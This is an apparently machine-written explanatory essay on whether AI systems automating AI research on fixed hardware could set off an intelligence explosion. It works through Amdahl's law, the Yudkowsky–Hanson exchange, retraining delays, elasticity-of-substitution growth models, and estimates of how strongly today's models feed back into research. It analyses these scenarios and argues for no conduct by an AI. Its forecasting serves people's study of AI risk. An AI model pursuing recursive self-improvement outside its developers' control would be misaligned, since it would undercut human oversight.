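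They changed their minds in 2012. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a much larger network of this kind on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. In that year's ImageNet contest, which allowed five guesses at what each photograph showed, their entry failed on 15.3% of the photographs and the runner-up on 26.2%. The training used roughly 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, which would have taken 16,000 years at a million operations a second, about the speed of the PDP-10.

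Hardware was only part of the reason the 2012 network succeeded. Nobody had assembled a labelled collection of photographs that large before 2009, and the network used some newer techniques, including one that randomly switches off neurons during training to stop the network from memorising its examples. But researchers had not been able to settle by thought alone whether the approach would work, and some excellent thinkers had judged it wrongly. In his 2007 interview with Discover, five years before the result that put neural networks at the centre of the field, Minsky listed them among the methods that were making little progress because they were too simple.

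Minsky also gave the general reason in that interview, which is that mathematics can predict what a simple theory will do, but the only way to test a theory of something as complicated as a mind is to simulate it. This counts against the idea that basic research needs little computing power. A researcher can think of a network design in an afternoon, but can't use any known theorem to predict how well it will learn language.

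The transformer, the design behind current language models, also got its first good results on a handful of chips. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) replaced the step-by-step reading of earlier networks with a mechanism that lets the network relate every word in a passage to every other word at once. The smaller model trained in twelve hours on eight chips and translated better than previously published systems. The larger one used about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which is trivial by 2026 standards but was enough to show that the idea worked well for translation.

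A laboratory limited to eight chips could have invented the transformer and published it as a better translation program, but it could not have shown what the design was good for in general. GPT-3 used more than 10,000 times as much compute as the original transformer, and researchers did not see a transformer pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions until around that scale. Later experiments measured how much of the transformer's advantage over earlier designs depends on scale.

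The computation needed for basic research depends on what counts as finishing it. Getting the idea took little computation in both cases. A first sign that it worked took about a week on two gaming cards in 2012 and half a day on eight chips in 2017. Learning that the transformer was a route towards general-purpose systems took a large training run. Some AI research doesn't need a large run. If a programmer finds a way to compute exactly the same network with fewer trips to memory, the model's abilities don't change, so a few minutes on one chip is enough to measure how much time the trick saves.

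### Mathematics without a laboratory

The view that basic research needs little computation should be strongest in mathematics, since a mathematician needs no experiments and a correct proof settles the question. In 2026 machines began to do a great deal of mathematics. A model could, for example, prove a conjecture that has been open for decades and then write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

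Turning a known proof into a form that a computer can check is different from proving an open conjecture, which requires finding a new argument. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, in an argument that few people could follow. If 50 AI agents under one researcher wrote a complete version of his proof in Lean in 11 days, they would be working from an argument that already existed.

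In both examples, the AI systems do their research without waiting for experiments. They need only a proof checker to verify their work, so they can learn whether an idea works almost as soon as they have it.

Success of this kind wouldn't carry over directly to AI research, because little of that research ends in a proof. It also wouldn't show that thinking needs little computation. Models can do mathematics because their developers trained them on very large numbers of chips, and running them takes additional chips.

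### When the researcher is a program

Research that needs no compute for experiments still needs compute for inference when the researcher is a machine. Minsky joked to WGBH that with unlimited resources he would duplicate himself and just stay home and think. A company that owns a capable model can do this with the model, but each copy needs hardware to run on. If Carlsmith's central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for the human brain is about right, a thousand human researchers supply as much computation as a thousand fast chips, without using any of the company's own chips.

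How much computation basic research needs depends on the problem. In the Fermat example, if each of the 50 agents kept one chip running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for all 11 days, the total would be about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or one two-thousandth of a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A real project could easily need ten times more or less. Even ten times more would be a small amount of computation for a company able to train a leading model.

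Original research could take far more computation, because failed attempts use it too. If a discovery takes a thousand attempts of that size, the total rises to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, half that of the training run. A company with 100,000 such chips would have to use half of them on this one problem for 11 days, or use fewer for longer. Published successes are weak evidence of how many attempts a discovery takes, since a company has no particular reason to announce the problems its agents failed to solve.

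More chips also help with some kinds of thinking more than others. Dozens of agents could work on the Fermat proof at once because it divides into many smaller statements that they can prove separately. If Sandberg was right that AI progress depends on rare insights that come one after another, extra agents would help much less, and a developer would gain more from making each agent think faster or better.

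Human researchers can find important ideas with very little computation, and in mathematics or exact programming they can often confirm them with little computation too. But the counterview doesn't hold for AI research as a whole, because for decades the field had ideas it couldn't evaluate, and researchers couldn't work out which ones to keep by thinking harder.

The argument that basic research needs little computation is weaker for machine researchers. A chip shortage wouldn't affect a human theorist, but it would limit how many machine theorists a company can run and how long each can work on a problem. But if the assumptions in the Fermat example are roughly right, a company with enough chips to train such a model also has enough to run it for a lot of thinking, at least when the problem doesn't require thousands of failed attempts.

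McCarthy believed that an AI system could raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI, although he said in 2007 that no system was yet good enough to begin. If he was also right that heavy computation is a sign of missing understanding, AI systems doing research might find ways to think that need much less computation, and the same chips could then run more of these systems. But they would usually still have to train a model to test whether a new way of thinking worked.

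## How faster testing could speed up a self-improving system

An AI system that does AI research spends part of its time thinking and part waiting for tests to finish. More hardware can shorten the wait. If each improvement makes the system better at finding the next one, the time saved builds up over many rounds. How much this matters depends on what share of the total time the tests take and how much extra chips can shorten them.

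### One research cycle

A researcher, human or machine, proposes a change, writes the code, trains a model with it, reads the result and chooses the next test. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an automated version of this process. The agent, a language model that can use tools and act over many steps, first reads a log of everything it has tried. It writes down its reasons for a new change and how much compute the test may use, edits the program and submits a training job. If the new model scores better than the best so far, the agent keeps the change as the new starting point, and otherwise undoes it.

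A test cycle can be very short. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes AutoResearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which an agent edits a training script, trains for about five minutes on one graphics chip and keeps the edit if the score improves. At five minutes per test, the agent could run at most 288 tests a day, even if it spent no time thinking. According to the *Guide*, the method works because the score is a single number that clearly shows which version is better. Results are harder to judge in most AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions how long it takes to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model.

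Chips speed up the training step and, if the researcher is a program, also proposing, coding and reading results.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) timed three agents as they carried out small research projects and wrote papers on them. The average project took between 4 and 13 hours, depending on the agent, and experiments accounted for 67–83% of that time. But when one agent repeated its projects on eight faster chips, its papers' scores fell slightly on average. Experiments can take most of the time without limiting the quality of the work. If an agent picks poor experiments, for instance, faster chips only let it finish them sooner.

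### More tests, larger tests and shorter tests

A laboratory that doubles its chips can run twice as many tests at once. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) compared one agent with a team of ten agents that shared a record of their results. The single agent finished 2.26 tests an hour, and the team finished 18.15, about eight times as many.

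Eight times as many tests don't necessarily bring eight times as much progress. A researcher who runs ten tests in a row can use each result to choose the next, while one who runs them all at once must choose them all before seeing any results. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* ran one test at a time because parallel tests would have made it harder to tell what each change did and why a test failed.

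The laboratory could instead make each test twice as large. The result would then be more likely to hold for the much larger model the company eventually trains, though the cycle would not get shorter. Experiments would have to determine how much larger the tests need to be.

The third option is to finish the same test sooner, but there is a limit to how much faster it can go. Training is a long series of steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of examples, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors. The next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so chips can divide the work within a step but can't run two steps at the same time.

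Suppose a test has 100,000 steps of one second each, which takes 28 hours. In each step, the chips spend 0.9 seconds on calculations that can be divided among them and 0.1 seconds exchanging results. Ten times as many chips would cut the test to 5.3 hours, and a hundred times as many would cut it to 3 hours. Adding chips could never cut it below 2.8 hours, and in practice the exchange usually takes longer as the number of chips grows. Developers can use fewer steps with more examples in each, but beyond a certain batch size the extra examples add little.

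Faster individual chips would help with both parts of the step. Better software can also ease the limit. Earlier language networks read text one word at a time, which added another series of operations that had to run in order within every training step. The transformer removed that series, so its developers could use many more chips.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job nobody speeds up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a fraction f of the time goes on work that becomes s times faster, then:

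overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, the overall speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f) and never passes it.

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, with 60% of the time spent on thinking and coding and 40% on tests.

| What changes | Thinking and coding | Tests | Whole cycle | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 days | 4 days | 10 days | 1 |
| Tests twice as fast | 6 days | 2 days | 8 days | 1.25 |
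| Thinking and coding ten times as fast | 0.6 days | 4 days | 4.6 days | 2.2 |
| Thinking and coding take no time | 0 days | 4 days | 4 days | 2.5 |
| Thinking and coding ten times as fast, tests twice as fast | 0.6 days | 2 days | 2.6 days | 3.8 |

When people do the thinking, doubling the speed of tests makes research 25% faster. Once AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the same doubling makes research 77% faster. Automating thought therefore raises the value of hardware. A laboratory whose researchers rarely wait for chips today could be limited mainly by chips soon after it automates their work.

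The 60:40 split is only an example. In the automated projects that took 4 to 13 hours, experiments took so much of the time that making every other step instant would have made the whole project only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives a similar calculation for chip design. If writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time and AI does it 20 times as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.235 times as fast.

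*Between Spark and Silicon* also warns that real work is rarely a strict sequence. *Athanor* (2026), for example, describes a research system whose agents start a training job and keep working while it runs. If thinking and testing overlapped completely in the ten-day example, thinking would be the slower step and would limit research to one result every six days, so faster tests would make no difference. After a tenfold speed-up in thinking, the four-day tests would be the limit, and doubling their speed would double the rate of research. Automation therefore raises the value of hardware even more when thinking and testing overlap. But overlap requires the agent to plan its next test before it knows the result of the last one.

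Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts Amdahl's law with Gustafson's law of 1988, which considers how much more work people can do in the same time with more processors. Faster researchers might also use some of their extra speed to plan tests better. If thinking three times as much about each test let them learn the same amount from half as much testing, the cycle in the example would take 3.8 days instead of 4.6.

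### Designers that run on the chips they improve

An older argument is about what happens when faster hardware speeds up the designers of the next generation of hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. Chalmers (2010) quotes it in *The Singularity* and traces the argument to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff.

Suppose the speed of computers doubles after every two years of research. AI systems as capable as human researchers take over the work, and they run on the computers they are improving. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of research takes one calendar year, and the one after that takes six months:

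2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the systems think 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and only about a day and a half of the four years remains. At the end of the four years, their speed would become infinite, which physics rules out. Chalmers replies that human thought is probably nowhere near the physical limits, so speed could still increase enormously before progress stopped.

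The series depends on these assumptions:

- Every doubling takes the same amount of research, however many came before it.
- The researchers move to the new chips as soon as they have designed them.
- Experiments and manufacturing speed up as much as thinking does.
- Physical limits are too far away to matter.

The economist Robin Hanson challenged the first assumption on a mailing list in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), asking whose computing power is supposed to set the pace. If it is all of humanity's, hardware should have improved as the population grew, but for most of history it didn't improve at all. If it is only that used in hardware research, doubling times should have shortened as companies hired more researchers. Hanson believed they hadn't, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers the following year would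 double the pace.

Extra researchers duplicate each other's work and have to wait for each other's results. One researcher thinking twice as fast avoids both problems, so Hanson's evidence against the series is weaker than it first appears. But if companies needed more and more researchers just to keep the doubling time constant, each doubling took more work than the last, and the assumption of two years of research per doubling is wrong.

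Each doubling of software efficiency can take less time than the last even if it requires somewhat more research. In a toy example from Eth and Davidson, each doubling takes 50% more research than the one before, but twice as many AI researchers work on it, so it takes 75% as long. If the first doubling takes two months, the total time for all the doublings approaches eight months.

Yudkowsky (1998) replied to Hanson that he had meant the series to illustrate feedback, not to serve as a technical argument. He conceded that he had no justification for continuing the doublings forever or for giving AI systems exactly human abilities. He still called the projection pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence beyond speed. Hanson answered that the scenario might be far too optimistic in other respects, so it couldn't serve as a lower bound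 without further defence. Hanson's logic was right, because an estimate that leaves out some things that would speed up progress isn't cautious if it also leaves out things that would slow it down. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and, according to Chalmers, no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends.

In the same exchange, Sullivan (1998) pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He saw no reason for the next step to be explosive when progress so far had been only exponential. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, answered a similar objection by distinguishing engineers who use computers from engineers who run on them. He guessed that giving Intel's staff computers from ten years earlier or later would change an 18-month doubling time by about a month. If the staff were software, chips six doublings ahead would immediately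 make them 64 times as fast.

In his equations, s is the speed of computers and y is the amount of time the researchers have experienced. Human researchers experience one year per year, so s grows exponentially with calendar time t. Researchers running on their own chips experience time at rate s:

dy/dt = s = e<sup>y</sup>, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

This reaches infinity at the finite time C. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and listed several of its assumptions, including that robots speed up along with the chips.

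Amdahl's law shows what happens without that assumption. Suppose the first doubling takes 18 months of research and six months of manufacturing, and only the research speeds up. The doublings then take 24 months, 15, 10.5, 8.25 and so on, approaching six. Progress approaches four times its initial rate, and computer speed keeps growing exponentially but never becomes infinite.

### Three loops that turn at different speeds

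The 1996 argument concerns computer hardware, but AI systems could also improve their own software. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give very rough odds that progress in the software loop and in each of the two hardware loops would accelerate on its own.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay in each turn | Odds of accelerating alone | Possible gain before physical limits |
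|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training algorithms, data and ways of using a trained model | About three months to train a new leading model | 50% | 10<sup>12</sup>-fold |
| Chip technology | Chip designs and the machines that make chips | Many months to adapt factories and produce new chips | 65% | 10<sup>6</sup>-fold |
| Chip production | The number of factories, which robots build and run | Years to build a factory | 80% | 10<sup>5</sup>-fold with energy captured on Earth |

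They think the software loop, though the fastest, is the least likely to accelerate on its own, because software ideas get harder to find, whereas twice as many robots can build roughly twice as many factories. In one of their scenarios, software therefore improves rapidly but slows after a thousandfold gain, followed by a long wait for chips.

Speeds also vary within each loop. Developers can make some changes to a trained model and test them in a day. A chip designer such as Nvidia can often have existing factories start making a new design right away. But ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips, has to build new machines, and factories then have to install them.

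Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to shorten the slow steps too. They think it is conceivable that effective compute could eventually double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. As evidence that chip production could reach such speeds, they point out that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days. This shows that physics allows some kind of computer to be copied rapidly, but it is little evidence of how soon a chip factory could do it.

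### Too few experiments

If the stock of chips stays fixed, a system can improve itself only through better software. Faster thinking then produces more ideas than the chips can test. Eth and Davidson propose several ways around this limit. The simplest is to develop better algorithms, so that each test needs less computing power. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run an experiment of that size.

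Whether this is enough depends on how large the tests have to be. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 tests, each using 1% of the compute of its final training run. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, tests of the old effective size need half as much compute, so the laboratory can run 200. But its next leading model will have twice the effective compute. If useful tests have to stay at 1% of that, each needs as much compute as before and the laboratory can still run only 100. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include Eth and Davidson, conclude from limited data that a software intelligence explosion would be ruled out if tests had to grow in this way. They say it is unclear whether they do.

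Eth and Davidson also suggest running small tests and using the results to predict what would happen at large scale. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. That shows the method can work for some measurements, but a company also needs to know whether a new algorithm that performs better in a small test will still perform better in a large one.

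Another possibility is to get more out of each test. Large numbers of AI researchers could check every experiment for bugs, choose the most promising ones and stop each as soon as the answer was clear. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which ideas would work. But if three-quarters of today's tests are wasted, eliminating all the waste would make testing four times as productive, and that gain could happen only once. Testing would need further gains of that size to keep up with a growing workforce.

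AI systems doing research could also concentrate on work that needs little training, such as writing better instructions for existing models or programs that let models use tools. Eth and Davidson imagine them giving up training altogether and designing intelligent systems by hand. *The Bitter Lesson*, by Sutton, describes a history that counts against this, in which hand-built methods repeatedly lost to methods that used more computation. However, humans built those methods, so the same pattern may not hold for AI designers.

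Eth and Davidson doubt that these measures would fully make up for fixed hardware. In the past, growing compute let researchers look for algorithms at scales nobody had explored, and there may have been easy discoveries at each new scale. They therefore lowered their estimate of how many times software improves twofold for each doubling of total research effort, from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2, a range that includes values below 1, at which progress slows down.

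### Months of retraining

Even a laboratory that could run unlimited experiments would still have to build the results into a new model. If an AI system can make a successor only somewhat better than itself, and each successor takes about three months to train, faster thinking can't shorten the gap between generations to less than that.

Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If efficiency improves thirtyfold, a developer could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. Companies also partly choose how long a run lasts, and they have more reason to finish early when progress is fast, because models become outdated sooner.

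In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note, Davidson estimated how much retraining would slow the acceleration of software progress. His middle estimate is that without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, because one doubling goes into halving the training time, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. For example, if one doubling of software would have been enough to double the pace without retraining, two are needed with it.

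His spreadsheet models give a much larger delay. With one set of assumptions, software reaches infinity in the model after five months without retraining and 16 months with it. If the first training run takes 30 days instead of 100, the total with retraining falls to ten months. Part of the delay occurs because the version with retraining uses half the chips for training, which leaves only half for research.

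The 20% figure applies if companies have already been shortening their training runs as progress sped up. The spreadsheet with the 100-day run is for a company that automates research suddenly, before it has had time to shorten its runs. Retraining is therefore a bigger obstacle to a sudden explosion than to a gradual one.

Both estimates also assume that training can become much shorter. An algorithm that needs half as many steps halves the time, but one that halves the calculation in each step saves less, because the chips still spend just as long exchanging results. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow progress much more if developers can't divide the work among enough chips.

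Developers can avoid some retraining by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run. Chan and colleagues list this as a possible workaround, but say it is unclear how far it can go and that there is no direct evidence of how much long training runs slow progress. If these improvements run out after a few rounds, the shortest possible training run sets the minimum time for each cycle of the software loop, just as six months of manufacturing did in the chip example.

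## Growth models of self-improvement on fixed hardware

A company that automates its research on a fixed stock of chips can run more AI researchers every time its software improves. But it gets no extra chips for experiments, and each new idea is usually harder to find than the last. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the extra researchers outweigh these two obstacles. Economists compare these effects with equations they first developed to explain how inventions make economies grow.

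### A model with two inputs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, built a simple model of this kind. A is the quality of a company's algorithms, K is its experimental compute, and L is the labour of its researchers. Algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt = θ × A<sup>φ</sup> × F(K, L)<sup>λ</sup>

F combines compute and labour into research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the effort makes progress 1.74 times as fast. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. When φ is 1, constant effort improves the algorithms by the same percentage every year, but when φ is below 1, that percentage shrinks as A rises, because ideas get harder to find.

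Now suppose an AI system can fully replace a human researcher and needs c units of compute to run. A company with H human researchers and I units of inference compute then has

L = H + A × I / c

For example, a company might have 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run 2,000 automated ones. If A doubles, the same chips can run 4,000, and total labour rises from 3,000 to 5,000. Experimental compute stays the same. How much the extra labour helps depends on how well it can substitute for experiments.

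### Elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the same research effort at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. The ratio rises by 2% if σ is 2, but by only 0.5% if σ is 0.5, because the company then needs both inputs in fairly fixed proportions.

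Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula in which this elasticity is the same at every mix of inputs:

F(K, L) = [γK<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1−γ)L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures the importance of compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K<sup>γ</sup>L<sup>1−γ</sup>. In the table, both inputs have equal weight, compute stays at 1 and only labour increases.

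| Labour | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, effort can never exceed 2, however many researchers the company adds. At 1, effort has no ceiling, but a hundred times the labour yields only ten times the effort. At 2, researchers can largely manage without extra compute.

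### When progress explodes

In this model, an explosion means that the growth rate of A rises without limit. The condition for an explosion depends on the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | Fixed compute puts a ceiling on effort, so progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | Extra labour always helps, but only in proportion to its weight |
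| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | Labour eventually does nearly all the work, so its weight stops mattering |

If φ were above 1, a constant human staff could produce an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so in their model an elasticity below 1 practically rules out an explosion.

Suppose φ is 0.3, λ is 0.8 and the two inputs have equal weight. The sum is 1.1 if the elasticity is above 1, so progress explodes, and 0.7 if the elasticity is exactly 1, so progress slows down. Once automated researchers far outnumber human ones, a thousandfold improvement in algorithms doubles the growth rate when the elasticity is above 1, cuts it to about an eighth when the elasticity is 1, and cuts it to less than a hundredth when effort is stuck at a ceiling. Even the explosive case therefore starts slowly.

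The condition φ + λ > 1 is equivalent to λ/(1−φ) > 1. This ratio, the return to research, is the number of software doublings per doubling of total research effort. Eth and Davidson put it at about 1–4 before allowing for fixed hardware. When the elasticity is 1, the return must be multiplied by labour's weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives compute a weight of about two-thirds, which cuts the return by two-thirds, to below 1.

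### Compute or experiments

The basic model leaves out Eth and Davidson's point that better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an improvement doubles both the number of automated researchers and the number of experiments, research effort doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. The condition for an explosion then becomes φ + λ > 1, even when the two are strong complements.

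This works only if researchers can keep running experiments of the old kind. In a second version of the model, Whitfill and Wu replace compute with the number of experiments near the scale of the company's largest models:

number of experiments = x × experimental compute / training compute

The factor x is the benefit of learning from smaller tests. If tests a thousandth the size of the largest run are informative enough, x is 1,000. Better algorithms don't change the number of experiments a laboratory can run, as in the earlier example, where it can still run only 100 tests. Using company data, Whitfill and Wu estimate that the elasticity is well above 1 in the basic model and near 0 in this one.

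Instead of continuing to train more powerful models, a company could hold capability constant for a while, train models with less and less compute, and use the compute it saves to run more experiments. Inference and training may also become more efficient at different rates. Automated researchers depend mainly on efficient inference, while most experiments depend on efficient training. If automated researchers and experiments are complements, the slower of these two improvements limits overall progress.

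### Davidson's case that the bottleneck is weak

Many economic estimates of the elasticity come from manufacturing. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American factories, and argued that an elasticity that low would end a software intelligence explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson responded in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He gave compute and labour equal weight and calculated how much faster than today software could improve if an unlimited number of AI researchers worked on today's chips.

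| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of software progress, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1.00 | No limit |

Estimates of the elasticity from the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Davidson thinks it is most likely between 0.83 and 1 in AI research.

One of his reasons is that the economic studies cover far too narrow a range of labour-to-capital ratios, often varying by only about a factor of two. In the worked example, doubling labour raises effort by 33%, 41% or 46% depending on the elasticity, and errors in the data could easily hide such small differences. A hundredfold increase raises effort to 2, 10 or 30 times its starting level, so studies of the small change are a poor guide to the large one.

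Factory studies also count workers without measuring the effect of making them cleverer or faster at thinking, as AI systems doing research would become. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times, which is about as much as the manufacturing estimate allows for unlimited labour. But that figure rests on only eight guesses, and the gain from today's level would be smaller because companies already employ some of their best researchers.

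Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because firms need time to reorganise around an abundant input. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganise research in days or weeks. He adds that with infinite labour, AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running experiments, though he concedes that this isn't practical. It wouldn't save hardware either, because the AI researchers would need chips to do the arithmetic.

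Davidson's strongest argument is that progress didn't slow over the past decade, as it should have if it depended on experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Those runs grew much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so fewer such experiments were possible. This counts against a hard limit. But research staffs grew over the same period, and the extra people may have compensated for having fewer experiments. That would be possible if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute were somewhat below 1, but not if the two were perfect complements.

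Davidson's range of 0.83 to 1 for the elasticity rests largely on his view of how fast progress could become. He finds a limit below 10 times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as optimising every part of the software. An elasticity of 0.83 gives a limit of about 30 times. He acknowledges that a sceptic could find a tenfold limit believable, and such a sceptic would have little reason to accept his range.

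He also points out that AI researchers could choose whichever route to better AI needs the least compute, so a compute shortage would prevent an intelligence explosion only if it blocked every route.

Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines this as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. He expects bottlenecks to make little difference at first, but by his formula they matter before labour has grown very far. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research about 32 times as fast, but if it is 0.83, research is only about ten times as fast.

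### Does the formula fit the past?

One objection in the online discussion of Davidson's note was that a low elasticity doesn't fit the history of AI. The formula treats the inputs symmetrically, so it also limits what extra compute can achieve without more labour. Participants roughly estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, and the research workforce by three or four. If the elasticity were 0.7, a shortage of researchers should have made additional chips nearly useless by now. Companies should also have spent a falling share of their budgets on chips as chips got cheaper, yet they kept spending heavily on them.

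Replacing compute with the number of near-frontier experiments avoids this problem. That number has changed much less than compute, and companies have to keep buying chips to maintain it as their largest models grow. The historical record is therefore evidence against a low elasticity of substitution between labour and raw compute, but much weaker evidence against a low elasticity between labour and large experiments.

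A thought experiment raises a different problem for a low speed limit. A company with OpenAI's chips but researchers who think ten times more slowly would presumably make much slower progress. If faster thinking helps all the way up to human speed, it would be odd for the benefit to stop just above it. But this would be less of a coincidence than it seems, because companies buy chips to suit their researchers, and a company with very slow researchers would have bought fewer.

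### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula for research effort because nobody knows how AI capabilities, human researchers and experiments combine. They ask how much a small improvement currently feeds back into research. Their measure is an ordinary elasticity (the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%), not an elasticity of substitution.

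Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. To find the strength of this loop, they multiply the responses along it:

loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

If the result is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even with the human workforce and chips held fixed, but if it is below 1, progress slows unless outside inputs grow.

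They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and experimental compute, which gives a return to research of about 1. Across models, each doubling of training compute is associated with about 4.5 more points on the index, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

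With a return of 1, each doubling of efficiency makes further ideas twice as hard to find, so research effort has to double to maintain the same percentage growth. Each doubling also adds 4.5 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by about 15%, the 4.5 points roughly double it, and progress continues at the same rate. If each point raises it by more than that, progress accelerates. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

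They estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code. Studies from that time had not shown that AI made engineers faster overall. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, and the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

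### The weakest inputs

The least certain number is how much research effort increases with capability. The fourfold gain is engineers' estimate for their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from the report on Claude Mythos Preview, while the score they use is for a different model. Research also depends on experiments. If human labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

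Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating this response from spending. If a company minimises its costs, the share it spends on an input indicates how much that input contributes. Older data imply that one point on the index is worth about as much as 15–30% more inference compute. On those figures, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers before one point added 15% to its research effort. No company publishes that share. They think it is probably still small, though OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

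However, the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points added 19%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table keeps the other assumptions the same.

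| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain per index point needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the 9% is already enough. Faster growth in research inputs raises the threshold, to about 23% if total inputs grew fivefold a year while efficiency tripled. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet accelerating on its own therefore depends on both growth rates, and neither is well known.

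### Growth spurts

A self-improvement loop can be strong enough at first and weaken later. Amdahl's law applies to training compute too. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one, the total compute can never fall by more than half. Improvements close to a natural limit run out even sooner. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

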